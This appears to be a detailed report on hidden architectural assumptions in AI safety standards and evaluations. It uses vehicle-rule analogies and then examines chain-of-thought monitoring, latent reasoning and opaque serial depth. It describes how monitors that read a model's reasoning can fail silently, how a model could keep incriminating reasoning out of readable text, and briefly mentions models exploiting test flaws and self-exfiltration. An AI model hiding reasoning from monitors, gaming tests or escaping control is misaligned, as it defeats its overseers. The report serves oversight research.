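# Hidden architectural assumptions in AI safety standards and evaluations

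## What an architectural assumption is and which documents contain them

AI safety laws, codes and tests set out what developers must check before and after they release a system. Many of them work only if the system has certain features, such as reasoning in text that people can read or starting each session with no memory of the last one. An architectural assumption is the assumption that a system has such a feature. When a new design lacks the feature, the rule may become impossible to follow or, worse, easy to follow but pointless. Regulators of older technologies have faced the same problem, and the car mirror is about the simplest example.

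US law requires an inside rearview mirror in every passenger car. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, the mirror must give a field of view at least 20 degrees wide from the driver's "projected eye point". It must also show a level road from no more than 61 metres behind the car to the horizon, with a driver and four passengers aboard at an average of 68 kilograms each. The rule bases the position of the driver's eyes on reference points from another standard or allows a location that suits "any 95th percentile male driver".

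A manufacturer can still fix a mirror to the windscreen of a robotaxi, but without a driver, nobody looks in it and there are no eyes from which to measure the 20 degrees. The car could still reverse into somebody, which is the danger behind the rule. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation listed a plan to deal with this. *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that vehicles without human drivers would face a "functional" requirement about detecting the cylinders that testers place behind the car, which would keep the rule's aim without relying on a driver's sight.

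### Stated and hidden assumptions

An architectural assumption is a feature of a system's design or use that must be present for a rule or test to serve its purpose. The definition includes use because some rules depend on things outside the system itself, such as a car's driver. It refers to purpose because a system can comply with a rule that no longer protects anyone, as a robotaxi may when it has the required mirror but no driver to look in it. The definition excludes assumptions that, if wrong, would make the rule fail for every design alike, such as that inspectors are honest or that the rule's limit is set at the right level.

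Some documents state the feature as a condition ("this test applies to vehicles with a steering wheel"). An assumption is hidden when the document relies on it without stating it. Usually there was no reason to state it, because every system at the time met the condition.

The American rules on windscreen wipers and defrosters have long assumed a human driver without stating it. The wiper rule uses angles from the presumed position of the driver's eyes to define the areas of glass that the wipers must clear, and the defroster rule uses the same areas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these standards, stated in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) that both rules are "premised on the assumption that a person needs an unobstructed view". It proposed adding an exception for vehicles without manually operated driving controls to the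 section of each standard that says which vehicles it covers. This would put into the text a condition that had been unwritten since the 1960s.

### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard prescribes a part or a method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), drawing on a workshop of regulators and scholars, defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated firm. The US brake rule contains both. Under one clause, the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*), while others set the distance within which the car must stop. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive and keeping the stopping distances, according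 to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

Architectural assumptions are easy to see in design standards, where a reader can find a word like "foot," but performance standards can contain them too. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* explains that the 1966 US car safety statute calls for performance requirements so that manufacturers can choose their own means of meeting them. Yet the same notice concedes that the standards have been based on the assumption of a human driver, partly because they tie test procedures to things that humans do.

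A test procedure can contain an architectural assumption, and it works as a design standard if regulators treat it as the only proof of compliance. For example, electronic stability control keeps a car from skidding out of a sharp turn. NHTSA tests it by fitting a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern and recording how the car responds. A car with no steering wheel could be stable and still be unable to take the test. In a 2016 letter to Google, the agency held that a manufacturer could not certify a car that the agency had no means of testing. NHTSA (2020) withdrew that reading, saying it had imposed "major design restrictions" because manufacturers had to build cars that suited the test as well as met the standard. Since 2020, a manufacturer may certify such a car with other good evidence, such as simulation or engineering analysis.

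Coglianese and colleagues describe a similar problem with nuclear plants, where a broad safety target may come with a modelling method so prescriptive that it brings back many of the drawbacks of a design rule. The US Office of Management and Budget has called it "misleading and inappropriate" to use the name "performance standard" when there is only one feasible way to meet the standard, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*.

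A missing steering wheel at least stops the test, but other assumptions fail without anyone noticing. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency tested heavy diesel engines at specific speeds and torques. This assumed that an engine that ran clean in the test would also run clean on the road, which need not hold for engines controlled by software. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how manufacturers programmed engines to pass the test and then switch to a more powerful and dirtier mode on long drives. Volkswagen later did the same thing, and its cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. These manufacturers meant to deceive, but a design can also break an assumption innocently. The test could not detect that its assumption had failed, so it ran as usual and produced a passing number.

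### The parts of an AI system

The AI rules refer to a few parts of a language model. The model is a very large calculation whose results depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, then software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

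Nearly all current language models are transformers, which calculate through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the tokens so far and passes its result to the next layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, an ordinary transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. For longer reasoning, the model has to write out intermediate results, which then become input for further calculation. Models trained to reason do this at length, and the text they write for themselves before they act or answer is called their chain of thought. The text is there because the calculation depends on it, and it is useful to safety testers only because people happen to be able to read it.

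The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Information outside it has no effect on the model's output unless training has left a trace of it in the weights. In tool use, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or to run a piece of code, and the surrounding software carries it out and places the result in the context window. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop of this kind, so that it can take many actions towards a goal with little human input between them.

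We therefore need to distinguish the model from the system built around it. The system includes the model, the standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools, any stored notes, and sometimes other models. Evaluators often test the model without the rest of the system that people use.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two published test sets, one on social bias and one on safety, to the same OpenAI model through the programming interface that testers normally use and through the public ChatGPT website. They asked each question three times by each route, both with web search on and with it off, and collected 4,812 answers. With search off, the website was less accurate on both sets. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points,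 and on one set it reversed which route did better. The accuracy gaps between the routes were small, about 2 to 3 points, but a question that the model declined in one setting often got an answer in another. The study covers one product, with single questions from logged-out users, so the figures do not transfer to other systems. They do show that results from testing a model do not automatically apply to a product that carries the same model name.

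### The documents and their force

Statutes are mandatory for the developers they cover. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and it adds duties for models with "systemic risk", at present those that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. That threshold is itself based on an architectural assumption, that a model's power comes mainly from the computation used to train it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework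 and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar duties from January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The code's Safety and Security chapter details how a provider can meet the Act's systemic-risk duties. It asks for two main documents: a framework that covers the company's whole method, and a Model Report on each model, which goes to the EU's AI Office before release. CSET says signatories get a "presumption of conformity", but the Act uses that phrase only for harmonised European standards. Until such a standard appears, the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

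Still, "voluntary" may understate the Code's influence. Coglianese and colleagues observed two decades ago that non-binding codes written to help firms meet a performance standard sometimes become the prescriptions that the standard was supposed to replace. A provider that wants certainty will do what the Code describes, and if that description fits only one kind of system, the provider has a reason to build that kind.

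A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. By itself, the framework is a voluntary promise that the company can rewrite. SB 53 gives it legal weight by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Code gives it weight among signatories. Both leave much of the content to the company. Under the Code, for example, providers decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must do so in advance. A regulator can therefore end up enforcing an assumption that a company's safety team made for its own convenience.

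Voluntary standards come from bodies that cannot force anyone to follow them. The international organisations ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI work, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. Either can become binding if a contract or law refers to it. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also issued draft guidelines on automated benchmark tests of language models.

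The last type of document is the evaluation suite, a collection of tasks and scoring software that testers run on a model. Evaluation suites have no legal force, but they probably contain more architectural assumptions than all the other types combined. US car standards print the test procedure beside the requirement, whereas the AI Act requires evaluation and leaves the choice of test to others. As a result, the details that a new design might invalidate are often in code that no legislature has seen.

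### Four assumptions and why authors make them

Four assumptions recur across these documents:

- The system's chain of thought shows an overseer enough of its reasoning to reveal a dangerous plan.
- The risk belongs to one identifiable model, so that a test of that model covers whatever the public will use.
- Every session starts from the same state, with fixed weights and no persistent memory (information that a system keeps from one session and uses in later ones), so that last month's test result still holds.
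- The system works slowly enough for people to review what it does, and to step in, within the time that the rule allows them.

Most of these fail like the diesel test, not like the steering machine. If a model reasons in its internal numbers, a monitor that reads the chain of thought still runs and reports finding nothing.

Even careful writers make these assumptions, because a test has to run on something and the only systems available are the ones that exist. The demand for rigour adds more assumptions. American law requires car standards to be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same answer, and NHTSA achieves this by fixing the conditions of each test in detail. A later design may lack any of those details. Vaguer rules last longer. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule that plants beside a railway must not become a fire hazard with one that keeps them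 three feet from the track. The first would still apply after almost any change in railways, but it gives much less guidance to the person cutting the plants. The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is a rule of the first sort. It still needs specifics, which are left to the Code, the companies and the people who write the tests.

An author can at least write the condition down in a sentence, because recovering it later takes much more work. To learn how its standards apply to vehicles without a driver, NHTSA examined 81 of those standards with help from dozens of industry and safety experts. It published the results in four volumes, and in December 2025 it was asking the public whether it had missed anything.

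## How to find the assumptions in a standard or test

When NHTSA reviewed its 81 standards, it knew to look for anything that needed a driver. A reader of an AI rule usually does not know which feature the next design will lack, so they have to look for every feature the rule depends on. This works best one clause at a time, because some clauses in a document can still apply to a new design when others do not.

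1. Take one clause, meaning the smallest piece of text that imposes a duty or produces a score.
2. Name the evidence or protection that the clause should provide, and the danger it concerns.
3. List what must be true of the system, or of how people use it, for the clause to provide that.
4. Remove one feature on the list and leave the others in place.
5. Record what happens to the clause, then put the feature back and remove the next one.

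The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because a clause often names an object instead of what the object is meant to provide. The mirror rule requires a mirror so that the driver knows what is behind the car. A reader who writes down only "a mirror" will wrongly conclude that the rule still works in a robotaxi.

A clause may still work after a feature is removed. A car without a brake pedal has a stopping distance, and a tester can measure it. The clause may also become impossible to meet, as the stability test did for cars with no steering wheel. This failure is visible because the manufacturer cannot finish the paperwork. A clause can also fail silently, when the developer meets it but nobody learns anything or gains any protection from it, as with the robotaxi's mirror.

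The last outcome is overreach, where the clause applies to systems it was not meant for, as the wiper rule does to a car with no driver. Overreach can look like silent failure because complying achieves nothing in either case. But silent failure leaves a real danger in place, such as a robotaxi reversing into somebody, while overreach guards against a danger the system doesn't have, such as rain blocking a driver's view.

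The AI Act's computation threshold relied on training runs that large being rare, and it is on course to cover more models than intended. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, since the Act's definition concerns the most advanced models. In a statement published with the chapter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold may soon stop singling out those models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass it within a few years.

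### Why silent failure is the most dangerous

People find out about visible failure and overreach because both hurt somebody who can complain. A manufacturer that cannot certify its car will take the problem to the regulator, and so will a small company given duties meant for a large one. Both can still do harm, and a visible failure may keep a safer design off the market for years.

After a silent failure, the developer has a pass and the regulator has a complete file, so neither has a reason to look again. The file may be identical to one for a safe system, and later decisions about where to use the system will rely on it. Developers may even favor designs that make a duty meaningless, because they are cheaper to take through the process.

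Engineers who monitor self-driving vehicles have a version of this problem. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the argument that the vehicle is safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator can show its claim is false, by crossing the threshold, but cannot show that it is true. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by looking for losses that occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator. That would expose a silent failure, but only after the loss, which is late for the kind of harm that the AI Act calls systemic.

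### The Code of Practice on chains of thought

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after a model's release. Signatories agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought, "if available". The evaluators also get the version with the fewest safety mitigations, with its chains of thought "as available".

The chains of thought should give evaluators evidence about why the model acted as it did, for example whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test. They can do this only if the model writes down its reasoning, the text reflects the calculation that led to the action, and evaluators can understand it.

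Suppose a new model uses latent reasoning, meaning it reasons in its internal numbers instead of in text. The provider then has no chain of thought to hand over, so that part of the duty lapses. The evaluators still have the model and can study its behaviour, but they lose their evidence about its reasoning. The provider has complied in full, and Measure 3.5 does not require it to report the gap, though another clause lists a less legible chain of thought among the things a Model Report might disclose.

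A model may also write text but do the important reasoning elsewhere. The provider can then hand over a chain of thought, which is arguably worse, because evaluators have pages of reasoning to read and no sign that the part they need is missing. The condition "if available" covers only whether the text exists, but the text is useful as evidence only if it is informative. How to measure that is a separate problem.

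Appendix 3.4, on the teams that run the Code's required evaluations, fares better. It promises them "adequate access" for that work, including, as appropriate, access to:

- activations, the numbers that the model's layers pass along as it runs;
- gradients, which show how a small change in one number would alter a result;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates how likely each next token is;
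- chains of thought and other technical details.

If the chain of thought disappears, the rest of the list still applies, including the activations, where latent reasoning takes place. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a provider could not easily withhold the activations of a model whose reasoning exists nowhere else. The clause still works, but it gives a weaker guarantee of evidence, because a test team can read a chain of thought directly but needs special tools to learn anything from activations, and the Code cannot ensure that those tools exist.

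Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators get the same access when they test a model for the provider's full risk assessment, which must take place before release. Those who study the model after release get only the access that Measure 3.5 offers. An evaluator could therefore examine a latent-reasoning model's activations in March, but only its behaviour after it launches in April.

The provider may also need neither group of evaluators if it classes its model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that would materially raise the risk. The appendix does not name architecture among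 these differences, so whether a change in architecture counts can depend on how well the provider has documented its own assumptions. If two models have equal scores but only the older one writes out its reasoning, a provider that had listed chain-of-thought monitoring as a safety mitigation would have to count its loss. If the provider had relied on the monitoring without listing it, the new model might qualify, unless the provider saw other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk had increased.

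### How safety engineers write assumptions down

Behind every safety rule is an argument that following it makes people safer, though it may never have been written down. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes that engineers sometimes call this an "implicit safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper objects that the term contradicts itself because a safety case has to be documented.

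Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle contains a claim, which the notation calls a goal. Arrows lead down from it to the smaller claims that support it, and end at circles that refer to evidence. A parallelogram contains an explanation of how the smaller claims support the larger one.

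Two further elements show the conditions the argument depends on. A context element defines or limits the scope of a claim. An assumption element, drawn as an oval marked "A", contains an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that must hold for the claim or the reasoning to be valid. In the standard's example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard, and the oval beside that argument reads "All credible hazards have been identified".

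A diagram of the chain-of-thought provision in Measure 3.5 might start with the claim that outside evaluators can detect dangerous reasoning after release. A context element would limit the claim to models that write out their reasoning. The assumption would be that the text reflects the calculation behind the model's actions. AI Office staff could quickly see from the diagram that a latent-reasoning model falls outside the claim, and that a model with uninformative text violates the assumption.

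In this notation, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, so authors need not repeat it lower down. That keeps diagrams short, but an engineer working on a distant branch may never see the assumption it depends on. The working group also warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

UL 4600 is built around the safety case. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, published in April 2020, was 281 pages long but did not specify which sensors manufacturers should use. Its numbered clauses come with "prompt elements", topics to consider in the safety case, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads on a freshly paved road.

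The standard grades these elements, which affects how freely a team may depart from them. According to Ratiu and colleagues, an element may be mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, or it may describe a pitfall. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a team may leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle and add others that the vehicle needs. An independent assessor then audits the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability. The scope statement published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the standard's lists as "non-exhaustive", so a team cannot assume it has finished when it reaches the end of them.

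Under both the Code's "if available" and UL 4600's permission to omit a topic, a requirement no longer applies when a design does not fit it. Under UL 4600, however, the omission leaves a gap in a document that an assessor has to check. That check is limited because the assessor may be an employee of the company and the result may stay private. Koopman said that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

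### Limits of the method

The procedure can find only the features that a reader thinks to list, though a long list of prompts helps. Removing features one at a time also misses combinations. Appendix 3.4 still works without readable text because activations remain, and it would still work without tools for interpreting activations because the text remains. A new design could remove both by reasoning without text and in a way that existing tools could not interpret.

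Readers also disagree about what a clause is for, and the outcome may depend on which purpose they assume. The analysis above assumed that the chain-of-thought provision in Measure 3.5 is meant to show outsiders the model's reasoning. Another reader might say it is meant to stop providers from keeping useful evidence to themselves. The text offers some support for this, since it elsewhere suggests monitoring aspects of a model that third parties cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. On that reading, the clause still works for a latent-reasoning model, because the provider has no chain of thought to withhold. When the purpose is in doubt, it is best to record the outcome under each reading.

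A regulator may also get around a clause's bad wording by interpreting it according to its purpose. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues provided for this in recital (i) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which says to interpret every commitment and measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and gives the pace of AI development as a reason. For example, Measure 3.5 provides for evaluators to have "adequate" access, and the AI Office could conclude that adequate access to a latent-reasoning model includes its activations.

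A signatory could fairly reply that the drafters foresaw that a chain of thought might not be available and chose to let the duty lapse, and that they named activations in Appendix 3.4, where they wanted evaluators to have them. Somebody would also have to notice the problem before the AI Office could consider it. NHTSA took four years to withdraw its reading of the stability test, even though the failure was visible from the start.

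## Readable reasoning: which frameworks rely on it and how to test for it

A right to read a model's chain of thought is useful only while the text is informative, and developers rely on the same condition when they argue that their models are safe. OpenAI does so most openly. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing, "a core pillar of our safety cases". *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence towards monitorability, so a system could be monitorable without a chain of thought. The OpenAI researchers accept that overseers could look at actions or activations, but add that "so far we have also relied on" the chain of thought.

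The company has other defences. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) begins with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally people. The probes are simple detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal numbers, so they do not need readable text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, isolated test environments and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. Even so, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called chain-of-thought monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy". An outsider cannot tell from "pillar" or "important part" which claims in a safety case would fail if the text stopped being informative. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation would show which claims depend on it.

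*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes reading the chain of thought as "an important mitigation for AI safety". Anthropic and OpenAI are both discussing how to move beyond it, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). Remarks in research papers bind a company less than its safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. Outsiders also have little to check these remarks against. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of the text (naturalness and faithfulness) and two on how well monitoring works (detection and uplift). Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

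The closest thing to a common industry position is the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asks developers to publish tests of monitorability and to avoid training the chain of thought (CoT) to "look nice", since polished text may no longer match what the model does. It also asks them to "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" until other methods of inspecting a model offer similar insight. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

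The Forum is unusual in stating its assumption. Standard architectures cannot reason at length without a chain of thought, and the Forum thinks monitoring plausibly depends on this. But the recommendation holds only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override it. A developer could therefore follow the brief and still build a latent-reasoning model if it judged the benefits large enough. The brief also sets no test for when those other methods have become good enough, so a developer can decide that too.

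### Why transformers write out hard reasoning

The Forum took its technical argument largely from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic giving their own views. The paper explains why a transformer has to write out intermediate results once a task needs more steps than its layers allow. Information can pass from earlier layers to later ones, and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can pass from a late layer back to an early one only when the model produces a token and the software feeds that token into the first layer.

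The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory. A model with more layers could get further before it had to write something down, but a long enough task would still require it to.

The "externalized reasoning property" described by Korbak and colleagues has two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The architecture supports only the first part, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. The second comes from training on human text, which inclines models to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers however it reaches them, which weakens the incentive to stay legible, and earlier experiments with it produced models that drifted away from readable English.

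The paper also distinguishes the necessity of writing out reasoning from the propensity to do so. Models often write out reasoning they don't need for the task. They have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and nobody knows how often the task required them to write such statements. The difference matters to an overseer because a change in training, such as a penalty for long reasoning, can remove a habit, while a necessity lasts as long as the architecture and the difficulty of the task stay the same.

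Even a model that must write down some of its reasoning may keep the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require extended planning, but they leave the question open. A safety case that relies on the chain of thought depends on that claim being true, as well as the one about transformers.

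### Designs that remove the need

Each of the following designs lets a model carry out more steps in a row without writing anything that people can read.

Recurrence is the oldest of these designs. A recurrent network keeps a set of internal numbers that it updates at each token and carries forward to the next, so its reasoning can continue across a whole document. A model with recurrent depth instead passes its data through the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives it more steps of computation per token.

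In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model reasons in a sequence of steps without converting them to words. An ordinary transformer reduces its final internal state to one token and uses that token as its next input, whereas a latent-reasoning model feeds the internal state back in directly. This preserves much more information than a single word could carry, but an overseer sees a list of numbers instead of text.

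Memory stored as activations has a similar effect over a longer period. A model that can save activations, load them in a later session, work on them further and save them again can continue its reasoning across conversations with nothing readable in between. Notes in plain English would avoid this problem because a person could read them at each handover.

### Opaque serial depth

An assessor needs a unit of measurement to compare how much hidden reasoning different designs allow. Counting layers works badly because engineers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do much more computation than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

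They describe a network as a circuit, a diagram in which numbers travel along wires between gates. Each gate can only add two numbers, multiply them, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. It counts the steps that have to happen one after another, not those that can happen side by side. A thousand people can add a thousand pairs of numbers at once, but extra people do not help when every sum depends on the previous answer.

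Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C of permitted size that compute f, of the longest path in C

"Permitted size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the number of weights in the network. Without a limit, one could replace any network with a huge table listing the right output for every possible input. Because the table would be shallow, the network would wrongly appear to do little reasoning. The definition also fixes the precision of the numbers, because more digits would let a single operation compute more.

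The next step is to decide which points in the calculation people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any readable point and the readable points that feed into it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs a very long serial calculation, but its opaque depth covers only the steps that produce one token, since an overseer can check the text before and after them.

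Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper limit, however, and the network's own code already describes one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark the readable points.
2. From each one, trace backwards through every operation that contributed to it.
3. Add 1 for each simple operation. For a sum of n numbers, add log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.
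4. Stop each path when it reaches another readable point, and keep the largest total.

The paper counts the steps in a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the same function (1 step), for a total of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3. The whole network therefore takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

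The same counting gives much larger numbers for a real model. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model with about 27 billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text so far. At the maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the limit is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662 steps. Nearly all of these come from the fixed stack of layers, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

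Checking a new architecture by hand can take several hours, but the team also released a calculator that analyzes a network's code in seconds and does not need a trained model. It overstates the depth by about 28 percent, giving 14,856 for the same Gemma model, because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice. The team also ran it on a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network, and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of weights per token. The comparison is loose because the test design had only 28 layers, and fewer layers also mean less depth. Still, it shows that changing the architecture need not make hidden reasoning easier.

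### How depth grows with each design

The formulas below show how the upper limit grows as a design gets larger. L is the number of layers, D the number of values that represent each token inside the model, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of reasoning steps. The last column applies the formulas to an invented model with 60 layers, D = 4,096, 131,072 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps. It leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

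| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | about 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) | 17.4 million |
| Black-box memory that persists between queries | no limit in terms of L, T and D | none |

Longer text hardly increases the depth of a transformer. In a recurrent network, doubling the text roughly doubles the depth, because the internal state passes through every token in turn. A latent chain of thought multiplies the depth of the whole stack by the number of reasoning steps, which developers have good reason to increase. If a system has black-box memory, the depth of what it has stored can keep growing for as long as people use it. A limit could be stated in terms of total queries, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think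 it would probably be too high to reassure anyone.

Recurrent depth multiplies L, so it does not have its own row. A model that runs its data through the same layers four times has about four times the opaque depth. That increase is modest compared with the second and third rows, unless the model can set the number of repeats.

### Objections to the measure

The result depends on which points the assessor counts as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition. The third row of the table assumes that nobody can read a latent thought. If a researcher had a tool that translated each one into words, and the assessor accepted the translation, the depth would fall back to the value in the first row. That judgment changes the answer for the invented model by a factor of 10,000, and the assessor may be the developer who wants to build the model.

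Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which points count as readable. One is to test whether an overseer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is to check how the point was trained. It is probably readable if the developer trained it to imitate human writing, though this is less likely if other rewards favored something else. Both methods help, but they turn part of a quick calculation into an experiment on a trained model. The same weakness affects ordinary transformers. If reinforcement learning gradually made a model's chain of thought unintelligible, the calculator, which is meant to detect silent failures, would keep returning the same number until somebody stopped counting the tokens as readable.

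Depth also measures how many steps a design permits, and a model may use few of them. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth even if one trained for a week and the other for a year. Gemma's upper limit of 11,662 does not mean that it follows plans 11,662 steps long, since most of those steps are multiplication and addition. Nobody has shown at what depth a model could hide a dangerous plan, so a regulator would have no good basis for setting a limit on depth.

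A readable point also shows only part of the calculation. Text diffusion models, for example, draft a whole text at once and revise it over several passes. If each draft counts as readable, their opaque depth is that of a single pass, much like a transformer's. But successive drafts of an answer don't necessarily show how the model reached it, whereas a written argument often does.

### Capability without written reasoning

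A tester can also measure how much reasoning a trained model actually does without writing it out. The tester gives the model increasingly difficult problems, allows it to write only the answer, and records the difficulty at which it starts to fail. Researchers put the problems on a common scale by estimating how long a skilled person would need to solve each one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method in the research behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, though its architecture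 is disputed.

Both figures are estimates of mathematical difficulty. Forty minutes of algebra may correspond to much more or much less than forty minutes of planning a cyberattack. A student also spends some of the time recalling methods and checking for mistakes, which a model may do in parallel. The nearly sevenfold rise between models is more reliable than either figure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted the direction in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight was likely to erode.

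A new architecture is only one thing that can make reasoning harder to monitor. In its November study, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs affect monitorability. As proxies, it measured how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did lower perplexity in the pretrained model.

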